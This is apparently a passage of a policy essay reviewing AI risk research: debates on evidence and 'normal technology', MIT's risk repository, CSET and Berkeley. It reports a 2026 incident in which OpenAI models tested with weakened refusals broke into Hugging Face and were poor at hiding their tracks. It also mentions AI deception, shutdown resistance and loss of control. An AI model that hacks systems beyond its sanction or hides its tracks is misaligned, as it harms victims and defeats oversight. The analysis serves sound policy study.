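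They also observe that different fields accept different evidence. Health policy relies on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policy accepts theoretical forecasts. The biology trial is close to ideal by the health policy standard, and most work on loss of control barely counts, though a careful argument about how an AI system might escape control could count as some evidence by the economic policy standard.

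The International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts under Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but one that waits may leave the public exposed. The right choice depends in each case on how bad each mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. A legislature can repeal a reporting requirement but cannot recall a model's weights after an open release, so evidence is much less useful if it arrives after the release than before.

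Even process rules impose burdens that Casper and colleagues tend to play down. They describe the downside of registering a model as a little extra paperwork, which seems about right. But another of their objectives would make developers monitor how people use their models and report on it regularly. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers of open models usually cannot see what their users do. For them, a strict duty to monitor would amount to a ban on open release. Such a ban is a substantive rule, so it needs the stronger evidence that Casper and colleagues accept such rules may require.

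### Extinction estimates and "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor, both of Princeton, have gone further than most of their co-authors. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, they wrote that estimating the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) "is not meaningful", because there are no past data to calibrate the predictions. We can check a weather forecaster's predictions of a 10 per cent chance of rain by seeing whether it rained on about a tenth of those days, but nobody can do the same for predictions of human extinction. According to Casper and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that policymakers should not act on speculative estimates of future AI risks.

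I think the argument is a good objection to false precision but a poor guide to policy. A ministry should not multiply a guess of 10 per cent by eight billion lives and treat the product as the expected loss. But an unknown probability is not necessarily small, and a government that does nothing is also relying on some view of the risk. Casper and colleagues cite the ozone layer, where scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it.

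*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the same two authors, offers a positive reason to expect less danger. In the version on the website of Columbia's Knight First Amendment Institute, they present their view as a worldview rather than a proposition to defend point by point, and reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI improves explosively.

The essay's central claim is about speed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers invent a method such as the language model, companies turn it into products such as a code editor, and people and organisations slowly adopt the products and adapt to them. Tests of a model are weak evidence of whether the products built on it are useful. In the biology trial, for example, models that did very well on written tests helped beginners only a little in the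 lab.

If AI spreads slowly, institutions have time to notice problems and respond. According to oliviahelens's critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the essay it criticises recommends that governments make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right and rely on resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm. The essay also warns that drastic measures aimed at superintelligent AI would make matters worse if AI turned out to be normal. The critic accepts that the labour market may well still be recognisable in 2035, but does not think gradual effects make a technology normal.

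The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can keep AI systems under control without making the systems share their aims. The disagreement about speed matters most for policy, because resilience depends on having time. A hospital can adapt to a new diagnostic tool over ten years, but slow adoption by hospitals offers no protection against a small group that uses a model as soon as it is released.

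The two Princeton arguments are also in some tension. Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of extinction risk because no past cases exist to calibrate them, yet they rely on past technologies to predict that AI will spread slowly. They could reply that there are many past technologies to learn from and no past extinctions of humanity. That reply works if AI belongs in the same class as electricity and computers, which their opponents deny.

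The essay gives limited support to politicians who oppose regulation in general, though they may find the phrase "normal technology" convenient. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars recommend recent work, notes that the essay's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and labour displacement.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 a real incident added evidence to this largely theoretical dispute. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and a few days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. Hendrix (2026) recounts in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* that OpenAI had been testing the models internally on a hacking benchmark, with their tendency to refuse such requests reduced. Anthropic soon made a similar disclosure about its own models,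 according to a ZDNET article reposted by SoylentNews.

Neither the marginal-risk framework nor most of the policy debate around it had prepared anyone for this kind of event. The framework's six steps are for analysing deliberate misuse of a model that its developer has published. In this case no malicious user was involved, and the models attacked while OpenAI was still testing them. The framework is meant to assess how much a release would add to existing risk, so it cannot help with harm that happens before any release.

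The incident also supports the argument for evidence-generating rules. The public first learned of the attack from the victim, which did not know whose model was responsible. If the agents had attacked a less observant target, the only likely source of evidence would have been disclosure by OpenAI. Casper and colleagues had warned in 2025 about depending on companies to volunteer such information.

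People immediately disagreed about what the attack had shown. Hendrix reports that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", which many observers took as an attempt to blame the AI rather than the people who had set up the test. The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) took a similar view three months later in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that commentators had accepted without question an industry story about the agents' power.

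Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist, co-wrote both the marginal-risk framework and the academics' articles on evidence. Her team also developed the benchmark, ExploitGym. She told ZDNET that it comes with an isolated environment that controls which outside services an agent can reach, but that companies can substitute another. She was commenting on how the test was run, and did not revise anything she had written about marginal risk.

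Kapoor and Narayanan revised their position in a September essay, AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking, because they gave too little weight to how uneven its abilities are.

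The last admission also affects the 2024 framework. When Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors judged the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding to be low, they stated under the sixth step that they were assuming the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. In the new essay, Kapoor and Narayanan think it plausible that AI agents will upset that balance. They say they cannot be certain, but that there is enough evidence to warrant urgent action. This is a reasonable response to new information, and the framework deserves some credit for stating the assumption so that people could check it. Their new position also comes much closer to supporting action before the evidence is complete than their earlier writing did.

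They still hold the larger view. They regard the incidents mainly as security failures and propose making companies liable for what their agents do. They also claim support for what they call the continuity hypothesis, which says that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while it is still fairly harmless. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks.

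I find this the least convincing part of the essay because we only know about the agents that somebody caught. Any agent that hid its tracks well would be missing from the record, so we should expect the record to contain only clumsy agents whether or not skilful ones exist. The incidents do show that some bad behaviour comes to light early, but they cannot show that all of it does.

Kapoor and Narayanan do at least name a test that could count against their framework, which is whether the public's fierce reaction to fairly small harms will lead the companies to change their behaviour. They consider the question open.

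## MIT and the cataloguing of AI risks

Debating which AI risks have good evidence requires some agreement on what the risks are, and in 2024 there was little. Companies, academics and governments had published dozens of lists that overlapped, left out different things and used the same words in different senses. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathered 43 of these lists into one public database and sorted their contents under two new risk taxonomies, which are schemes that categorise AI risks by cause, domain or harm. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the critique of evidence-based policy, also co-wrote the repository with nine others.

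MIT FutureTech, which mainly studies what drives progress in computing, hosts the repository. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which now runs it, describes FutureTech as a joint venture of MIT's computer science laboratory and Initiative on the Digital Economy. Several of the ten authors work at the University of Queensland in Australia, one is at the Future of Life Institute, and two are at Harmony Intelligence, a company that tests AI models for risks. Coefficient Giving paid for the work and, according to Slattery and colleagues, had no role in its design or analysis.

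### Finding and copying the lists

Slattery and colleagues criticised existing lists of AI risks because authors could mean quite different things by "privacy" or "existential risk", and because many lists mixed causes with harms. For example, "humans create dangerous AI by mistake" describes how something goes wrong, while "misuse" describes a kind of harm, so it is unclear whether one contains the other. The team decided it needed one scheme for causes and another for harms.

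The researchers registered a search plan in April 2024, then searched Scopus, a large index of academic work, and seven preprint servers. Their search combined terms for artificial intelligence, frameworks and risk. Two people screened the results with software that learned from their choices. After they had labelled 264 random records as relevant or irrelevant, the software ranked the remaining records, with those most likely to be relevant first.

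The screeners had planned to stop once they had met four conditions, such as seeing 50 irrelevant records in a row. They met three but had not yet found every paper they already knew to be important, which was the fourth. One of these papers was still several thousand places down the ranking. They switched to a different ranking model, which put the missing paper among its first two suggestions. They had noticed the problem only because they were looking for that paper. They also rechecked rejected records, followed citations in both directions and asked the included documents' authors what the screeners had missed.

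The team favoured broad documents and left out those that covered only one industry, place or kind of risk. It added the exclusion for single-risk documents after registering its plan. Under these rules, a general survey with one line on how AI could help someone make a biological weapon would qualify, but a thorough classification of the ways it could do so would not. The team later made an exception for a report on the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, led by Lewis Hammond, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the repository now has a category for that subject.

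Five people then divided up the documents, copied each risk word for word into a spreadsheet with its page number, and met to settle difficult cases. Slattery and colleagues concede that having two people extract and classify every risk would have reduced errors, and that they have not tested whether outsiders would classify new risks the same way.

### How two older schemes became two new ones

To build the taxonomies, the team used "best-fit framework synthesis", a method from health research. Researchers choose the published scheme closest to what they need and try to fit all their material into it. They then change the scheme to make room for whatever does not fit, and repeat until nothing important is left over. This is quicker than inventing categories from scratch, but the starting scheme influences the result, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge.

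For causes they started with a 2016 classification of the "pathways to dangerous AI" by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He had asked when a system became dangerous, and whether people had made it so on purpose or by mistake, or whether the danger came from its environment or the system itself. After three rounds of changes, the team had three questions to ask of any risk:

1. Does a human or an AI system cause it?
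2. Is it an expected result of pursuing some goal (intentional), or an unexpected one (unintentional)?
3. Does it happen before or after deployment, meaning use by customers rather than only by developers?

Each question also has an "other" option for risks that are ambiguous or fit both answers.

To classify harms, the team started with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks, led by Laura Weidinger of DeepMind. Attacks on AI systems, races between developers, weak governance, and the failure of AI systems to do what people want did not fit well into its six areas. The team put the first three under existing headings and created a seventh domain for the last. These additions covered much of what Oxford and Cambridge had studied for a decade.

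The seven domains contain 24 subdomains, one more than at launch. The table gives their shares in the March 2026 version. Each entry counts towards only one domain, but most documents cover several.

| Domain | Share of entries | Share of documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 73% |
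| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 19% | 77% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 78% |

The seventh domain, which 78 per cent of the documents mention, includes ordinary unreliability, mentioned by 56 per cent, and systems whose decisions nobody can explain. Only 49 per cent mention AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, and 26 per cent mention dangerous capabilities such as deception or skill at hacking. The 78 per cent figure therefore does not show broad concern about losing control of AI.

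### What the growing numbers mean

| | August 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | 43 | 74 |
| Risks | 777 | 1,725 |
| Cause: AI / human / other | 51% / 34% / 15% | 42% / 38% / 20% |
| Intentional / unintentional / other | 35% / 37% / 27% | 35% / 35% / 30% |
| Before deployment / after / other | 10% / 65% / 24% | 13% / 62% / 25% |

The share of risks that authors attribute to AI fell between 2024 and 2026 because the team added 31 documents with a different mix of concerns, not because AI systems became less to blame.

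The number of entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository depends heavily on how finely each author divides a subject. A list of ten types of toxic speech adds ten entries, while a whole chapter on arms races may add only one. According to the repository's *Repository Update* (2025), 13 documents added in December 2024 brought about 300 new entries, or about 23 each. Nine added in April 2025 brought about 600, or about 67 each, and another nine in December 2025 brought about 200.

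The sources may also become less independent. Risto Uuk, who co-authored the repository, appears to have led one of the frameworks added in 2025, which covers 18 of the 24 subdomains. One document among 74 matters little. But if future authors use the repository as a checklist, as its makers recommend, and the team then adds their lists to the database, some of the apparent agreement in the field will come from the repository itself.

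### A bioweapon under both schemes

Suppose a terrorist uses a commercial chatbot to help design a pathogen. Under the causal scheme, this risk is caused by a human, intentionally and after deployment, which is the most common combination in the database, with 18 per cent of entries. Under the domain scheme, it falls under malicious actors and misuse, in the subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

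Now suppose a paper warns about the same danger by saying that future models may be able to give step-by-step instructions for making weapons. This entry would probably go under dangerous capabilities, in the seventh domain, and its cause and intent might both be coded as "other". Slattery and colleagues classify a risk as its author presents it and choose the single most relevant subdomain. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same team, concedes that AI help with a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Anyone looking for every database entry on biological weapons has to check at least two places.

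The causal scheme does cover the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, which an AI system caused before deployment. If the break-in was a means to the agents' goal, it was also intentional. Fewer than 2 per cent of the repository's entries combine all three attributes. Slattery and colleagues had warned that too much attention to risks after deployment "may blind us to threats from development itself". They could not have predicted the attack from their percentages, but the small share did indicate an area that other researchers had neglected.

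### AIR 2024: a catalogue built from rules

According to *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), Zeng and colleagues (2024) built the taxonomy in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* from eight regulatory frameworks from the European Union, the United States and China, and from 16 policies from nine AI companies. Its four levels run from four broad categories, through 16 and then 45 narrower ones, to 314 specific risks. The broad categories are system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks.

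A taxonomy assembled from company policies and regulations will be detailed on prohibited content and thin on failures that no rule yet covers. Company policies mostly restrict what customers may do with a model. They can forbid writing malware or harassing someone, but there is little point in forbidding a model to deceive its developer.

The repository's own tables support this. They list a 2024 document by Zeng, presumably AIR 2024, as covering 11 of the 24 subdomains, with none under AI system safety. Some of the gap may come from the copying. The document seems to have been in the batch of 13 that together added only about 300 entries, so the team cannot have copied all 314 of its specific risks. The spreadsheet also has columns for only a category and a subcategory, while AIR 2024 has four levels, so some relevant details could have been lost.

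AIR 2024 has a practical advantage, because a category taken from a rule suggests a test of whether a model breaks that rule. *AIR-Bench 2024* is a benchmark that uses the four-level scheme to test the safety of AI models. The MIT catalogue has no equivalent. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) says that the repository's comprehensiveness limits its operational use, and that the repository "does not, and does not aim to, show how any one risk is measured". This criticism comes from a rival taxonomy for auditors, but it is correct. A bank that wants to know whether its loan software discriminates will find many descriptions of discrimination in the repository but no method of checking for it.

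### Counting mentions and judging severity

The repository sorts risks by the kind of harm rather than its size, so it has no category for catastrophic risk and puts a deepfake scam in the same domain as an engineered pandemic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), one of the documents added in December 2025, covers six dangers, including weapons, cyberattacks, and sudden and gradual loss of control. These fall under four different domains in the repository.

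There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because the same kind of cyberattack can close a company's website for an afternoon or cut off a country's electricity, and an author often can't say which to expect. But the arrangement also gives each subdomain the same standing. Unequal performance across social groups has one row, and so does the possibility that AI systems will resist being shut down. Specialists in either problem are unlikely to see the other as equally urgent.

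The number of entries on a risk does not show how likely or severe it is, because authors write about what they know, what has already happened, or what other authors have written about. Slattery and colleagues say that they could not capture likelihood or severity, and many of their sources gave no estimates they could have used. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, for example, assigns neither probabilities nor severity to the dangers it describes.

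Some of the advice to users goes further than the data allow. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could direct training requirements at risks caused by humans and technical standards at risks caused by AI. They cite each group's share of entries, which does not measure its share of harm. They also say that their map reveals "safe harbors" for innovation, where the risks are well understood and manageable, but a list of risks cannot show that any of them is manageable.

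The makers' best reply is that they always planned to do more than list risks. Neil Thompson, the head of FutureTech, said in an announcement by MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory, that they were "starting with a comprehensive checklist" and would later ask experts to set priorities. They did so in late 2025, when Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks for the next five years, based on the repository's subdomains. In each of three rounds, the experts could read one another's anonymous ratings and reasons before revising their own.

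Assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, the experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Together these five subdomains account for only about 18 per cent of the repository's entries, and none of them is among the six with the most entries. Competition between developers had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities, but accounts for about 1 per cent of entries.

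The probabilities are harder to accept. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for dangerous capabilities. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent. The implied chance is lower because they are not independent and some overlap, as the bioweapon example shows. But it cannot be lower than 21.5 per cent, the figure for the most likely single risk.

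The definition of catastrophe is part of the explanation. The experts could count an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, did civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, or cost more than $100bn, which a single severe hurricane can do. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. People willing to spend three rounds rating AI risks may also be more worried than most. The ranking is therefore more useful than the percentages. A research centre can learn from it that specialists consider competition between developers a serious and under-described problem, whether the chance of catastrophe is 17 per cent or 2.

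### Incidents, mitigations and laws

The team has since applied its categories to other material. In April 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced a tool that uses a language model to sort reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI has caused or nearly caused harm. The tool classifies each incident under both MIT taxonomies and rates its severity. Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, called it a proof of concept. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* now presents the results in interactive charts.

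Severity ratings add information the original repository lacked, but only for harms that have happened and been reported. They will therefore cover many incidents of a chatbot insulting customers but omit any danger that has not yet caused harm, however probable it is.

The second extension is a list of measures to address the risks. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* describes a rapid review of 13 frameworks published between 2023 and 2025. The team extracted 831 measures and sorted them into 23 subcategories under four categories, which are governance and oversight, technical and security measures, operational processes, and transparency and accountability. The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls the scheme a draft and plans a fuller review. The list has the same weakness as the first catalogue, because a measure that appears in many frameworks may not be effective.

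The third covers laws and other official documents. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues worked with two researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on a pilot covering more than 950 documents from AGORA, a collection of AI laws, standards and similar texts (*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2025). They used language models to record which risks each document dealt with and which industries and organisations it applied to. By April 2026 the number of documents covered had passed 1,000, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

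This may be the most valuable of the three, since a legislator could use it to find risks that existing laws neglect. That use depends heavily on accurate labels. To choose a method, the pilot compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents. This was a sensible first check, but it is a small basis for trusting the labels on another 950, especially as a statute's scope can depend on one definition or exemption.

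### Who uses the catalogue

The clearest evidence of official influence is the International AI Safety Report. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says the report's 2025 and 2026 editions both cite the team's work. The initiative also counts more than 360 citations in total and 370,000 website visitors. The company Credo AI says it built a set of controls for its customers partly on the repository and the list of mitigations. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, says the taxonomy helps it map real incidents.

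There is much less evidence that governments have adopted the work. The Initiative says that policymakers use it to inform risk assessments, but names no government or standards body that has adopted either taxonomy. It mentions talks at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. NIST's website hosts Thompson's slides, *Global Perspective AI Incident Management*. This shows that officials were willing to listen to him, but not that they wrote his categories into a standard. Berkeley researchers, by contrast, wrote a risk-management profile designed to fit NIST's framework.

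Slattery and colleagues hope that the repository will help regulators interpret vague terms, such as "high-risk AI systems" in the European Union's AI Act. The repository's 1,725 examples may help an official think of cases, but the Act's own definition and list of high-risk uses take precedence.

### Why a university would build one

A catalogue like this suits academic life. A systematic review has a recognised method, so reviewers who know nothing about AI can check whether the team registered a plan, searched properly and reported its exclusions. It also attracts citations, because anyone writing a paper on AI risk needs a source for the claim that there are many kinds of risk. A researcher who designed an inspection regime for data centres might do more useful work but receive far fewer citations.

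The work is easy to fund and divide because each extension has a clear product. Coefficient Giving supported the repository, while Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the survey of experts. The bank reviewed the survey's design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence data collection or analysis. The Initiative's staff page lists many undergraduates and short-term fellows, who can learn to classify documents in weeks. Updating the database is less attractive work. Between March and December 2025, the team received 78 suggestions for new documents and accepted nine. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository's future depends on continued support, and promise to label it as an archive if they can no longer maintain it.

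The database also benefits from being neutral about which risks matter most. Researchers who worry about biased hiring software and those who worry about extinction can both find their concerns in it without accepting each other's priorities. A university can publish it without taking a side, and a company can use it without admitting that its products are dangerous. But once the team asked which risks were worst, it had to defend a definition of catastrophe and some startling probabilities.

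These incentives were probably not the only reason for the project. Saeri is a psychologist, Slattery has a doctorate in information systems, and Michael Noetel specialises in systematic reviews and surveys of experts. People with that training would probably respond to a confused literature by reviewing it, whoever was paying. Their expertise also helps to explain which subjects the Initiative leaves to others. It studies how companies respond to AI risks, which is one of the eight questions for comparing the centres, but it lists no workstream on compute governance, the verification of international agreements, liability or open model weights. The database includes other people's warnings about some of these subjects. Under "governance failure", for instance, it records the difficulty of deciding who is liable when an AI system causes harm, but does not try to resolve it.

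## Georgetown and Berkeley: security studies and standards

Two American centres that work on frontier risk write mainly for officials and the companies those officials oversee, and less for academic reviewers. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) writes reports and briefings for Congress, the Pentagon and the White House. Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) writes guidance that AI developers can follow alongside official standards.

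### The grant that created CSET

CSET opened in 2019 in Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists a founding grant of $55m over five years. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, added $8m in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists another $38.92m over three years. The three grants total $101.9m, roughly five times what the same funder gave Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 and 2018.

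The funder, Open Philanthropy, was concerned about catastrophe. It agreed with critics who said that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents. It also worried about arms races and about crises in which a country strikes first for fear of losing its weapons. It hoped that better advice would lead the government to take these dangers more seriously. Helen Toner, one of CSET's founding staff, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy.

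Open Philanthropy also published its concerns that advanced AI might be too poorly understood for anyone to give useful advice on it, and that drawing attention to it might bring premature regulation. It said it would have to reconsider its support if the founding director, Jason Matheny, left. Matheny went to the White House in early 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave the $38.92m a few months later, when his successor, Dewey Murdick, was director.

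For several years CSET mostly studied China, chips and the technical workforce. Its researchers translated Chinese documents, traced the semiconductor supply chain and used hundreds of millions of LinkedIn profiles to study cybersecurity workers. According to CSET's *Funding Policy*, the research agenda comes partly from questions policymakers send in and partly from what staff think decision-makers need. In 2019, officials in Washington had many questions about China and probably very few about losing control of AI. Murdick said the funding freed researchers from short-term deliverables, so they could have spent more of it on catastrophic risk, but the centre seems to have followed policymakers' interests more closely than its funder's concerns.

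### Analysts and internal review

CSET's *Foundational Research Grants* describes the in-house researchers as fellows and analysts, which are staff posts rather than tenured professorships. CSET reported in 2021 that it had more than 50 full-time staff, had published over 120 reports, and had former employees working for the National Security Council and Congress. The founding grant had named preparing people for policy jobs as a goal, so CSET partly intends for its researchers to leave for government.

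CSET can also publish a report without an outside referee's approval. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) thank two people for feedback on drafts, including Cara LaPointe, CSET's director of analysis. Senior colleagues can catch mistakes, but they share an interest in the centre's reputation and deadlines. Some of CSET's work does go through academic selection. In 2024, members of its data team presented a paper at AAAI, a large AI conference, on whether computing power is the main constraint on AI research.

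### "Decoding Intentions" and OpenAI's complaint

In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner. They applied to AI a familiar problem from the study of war and diplomacy: how to tell whether a rival means what it says. They proposed looking for costly signals, which are statements or actions that will do the sender political, reputational or financial damage if it fails to follow through.

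| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public commitment | A promise to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Over time, as it keeps the commitment | Continued verification, or accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover some of the cost | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

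The paper's three case studies covered military AI, governments' commitments to "democratic AI", and companies' releases of language models. The case study on language models caused the trouble. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the race to the bottom on safety that its release may have started. It praised Anthropic for initially holding back its chatbot Claude.

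Toner was then on OpenAI's board. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reprimanded her in an email, saying the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it over a data breach. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, also citing the Times, reports that he tried to remove her from the board. In November the board dismissed Altman. He returned within days, and Toner left the board.

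Fortune (2024) quotes Toner as saying that the four directors who removed Sam Altman had come to distrust him over several years. She also said matters came to a head after the think-tank paper, but her account suggests that the paper alone did not get him fired. Toner was on one side of a bitter dispute, and OpenAI did not answer the magazine's request for comment.

Altman's objection had some basis, since a director who publicly compares her company unfavourably with a rival may well create legal and commercial problems for it. But Toner was also a researcher whose readers needed a frank assessment, and it was hard to fulfil both duties. CSET's current rules require staff to disclose outside interests to their managers, and provide for disclosure in reports or withdrawal from a project. These rules mainly guard against an author being too kind to a company, which was not Altman's complaint.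 He could threaten her seat at OpenAI but not her job at Georgetown, so the university post gave her some independence.

One weakness of the method is that outsiders can rarely be sure whether a company wanted to release a delayed product sooner. If it didn't, the delay isn't a costly signal of restraint. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner acknowledge that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that officials may misread signals without enough context.

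### The work on automated AI research

CSET has addressed the technical side of frontier risk partly by funding outside research. Two calls, both titled *Call for Research Ideas*, offered up to $750,000 a project, one for work on assuring general-purpose systems and the other for work on how developers release frontier models. One grantee, the non-profit OpenMined, helped Anthropic and the British government run a testing exercise in 2024 that allowed scrutiny of a proprietary model without exposing its secrets. CSET also held a workshop on AI agents that year.

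*When AI Builds AI* came out of another workshop, a closed day-and-a-half meeting in July 2025. Researchers from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits discussed what would happen as AI systems did more of the research needed to improve AI. The two main dangers they saw were that people would understand less of the research process and have less time to notice and correct problems. Some participants also feared that an AI system could use the process to pursue aims of its own.

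They disagreed about how far automation would go, which Toner and colleagues attribute to different models of research. In the explosive model, AI takes over a growing share of the work, faster research soon removes the remaining obstacles, and an initial productivity gain of perhaps 20 per cent rises to tenfold, then a hundredfold. In a second model, automation also advances, but new discoveries become so difficult that research stops accelerating and capabilities level off early.

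A third model borrows Amdahl's law from computer science, under which the parts of a job that nobody can speed up limit the speed of the whole. If AI did 80 per cent of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the remaining 20 per cent, research would go only five times faster. In the fourth model, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so it may be very fast without replacing them.

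More evidence may not settle which model is right. If AI systems start to write nearly all of a company's code, someone who expects an explosion will see one more obstacle gone, while someone who expects a plateau can reply that coding was unusually easy to specify and check, and that the next task will be harder. Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. This is a problem for evidence-based AI policy, which depends on agreement about what the evidence would show.

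They still want better indicators. They sort research tasks into four ascending levels: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas, and setting strategy. When they wrote, they knew of benchmarks for the first two levels but none for the others, and progress on the upper levels might become visible only shortly before full automation. So they also suggest tracking how companies divide research spending between people and AI, how often people review the AI's work, and how long companies use a model internally before releasing it.

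The workshop did not settle on strong recommendations. Participants generally favoured more transparency, and some with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information informally with officials. Toner and colleagues warn that strict disclosure duties could make companies more guarded, for example by giving their lawyers more say over what they share. That concern is reasonable, but informal sharing leaves the public dependent on private conversations. They also note that California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice reveal little about how far companies have automated their research.

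The rest of the advice reflects the centre's focus on security. Toner and colleagues present automated research as a source of "major strategic surprise". They note that controls on chips could slow rivals' automation, and suggest that the United States and its allies consider gathering intelligence on foreign AI companies. Oxford's technical researchers, by contrast, might respond to the same danger by asking how to inspect a data centre with its owner's consent.

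The report's strength is the range of views behind it. Its co-authors include Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid progress, and its acknowledgements thank Sayash Kapoor, who does not. Discussions at the workshop also led members of the two camps to publish an article on where they agree. However, the evidence that AI is speeding up research is thin. Toner and colleagues cite private conversations and the experience of one researcher, which may not be typical. He said that, on well-chosen tasks, a model took 30 minutes to do work that would have taken him hours.

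Frontier risk is still a small part of CSET's work. In the *2025 Annual Report* (2026), Toner, by then interim executive director, lists it last of four priorities, after the American and Chinese technology sectors, the use of AI in national security, and a project to map scientific research. None of the seven research teams in the report is devoted to it. The list of gifts for 2025 does not include Open Philanthropy, although that does not prove its support has ended. The largest donors that year were Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. Apple and Nvidia gave smaller sums.

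### Berkeley's risk-management profile

CLTC is part of Berkeley's School of Information and started with $15m from the Hewlett Foundation. The foundation also gave CSET $2m in 2019 for work on AI and cybersecurity, including the risk of accidents (Hewlett Foundation, *Georgetown University*).

Its main work on frontier AI builds on the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST, the US standards agency, published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and applies to any AI system. It divides risk management into four functions: *govern* (who is responsible), *map* (what could go wrong in a given setting), *measure* and *manage*. The framework works well for a hospital that buys software to read X-rays, because the hospital knows what the software is for. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every setting, so it has particular trouble with *map*.

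NIST expects others to write "profiles" that adapt the framework to particular uses. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), by Anthony Barrett, Jessica Newman and six colleagues, does this for the developers of large models. It also draws on ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on managing AI risk. Dan Hendrycks, one of the co-authors, directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction. The profile gives priority to these steps:

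1. Take responsibility for the risks that the developer is better placed to assess than its customers are.
2. Identify foreseeable uses of the model, including misuse and abuse.
3. Set limits beyond which a risk is unacceptable.
4. Ask whether the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm, for example because many products built on it would fail in the same way.
5. Have red teams, people who deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, look for dangerous capabilities.
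6. Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet.
7. Reduce the risks, for example through independent audits or gradual release.
8. Tell users, regulators and companies that build on the model what could go wrong.

The developer should return to these steps at each major decision about whether to proceed, during development as well as at release. The profile therefore covers dangerous tests inside a company, which the marginal-risk framework for open models did not. The sixth step also differs from that framework. It requires a developer with no good measurement of deception to keep deception on its list of risks, whereas Stanford's measurement researchers might prefer to wait for evidence. The drawback is that a company can fill a risk register with vague entries and change nothing.

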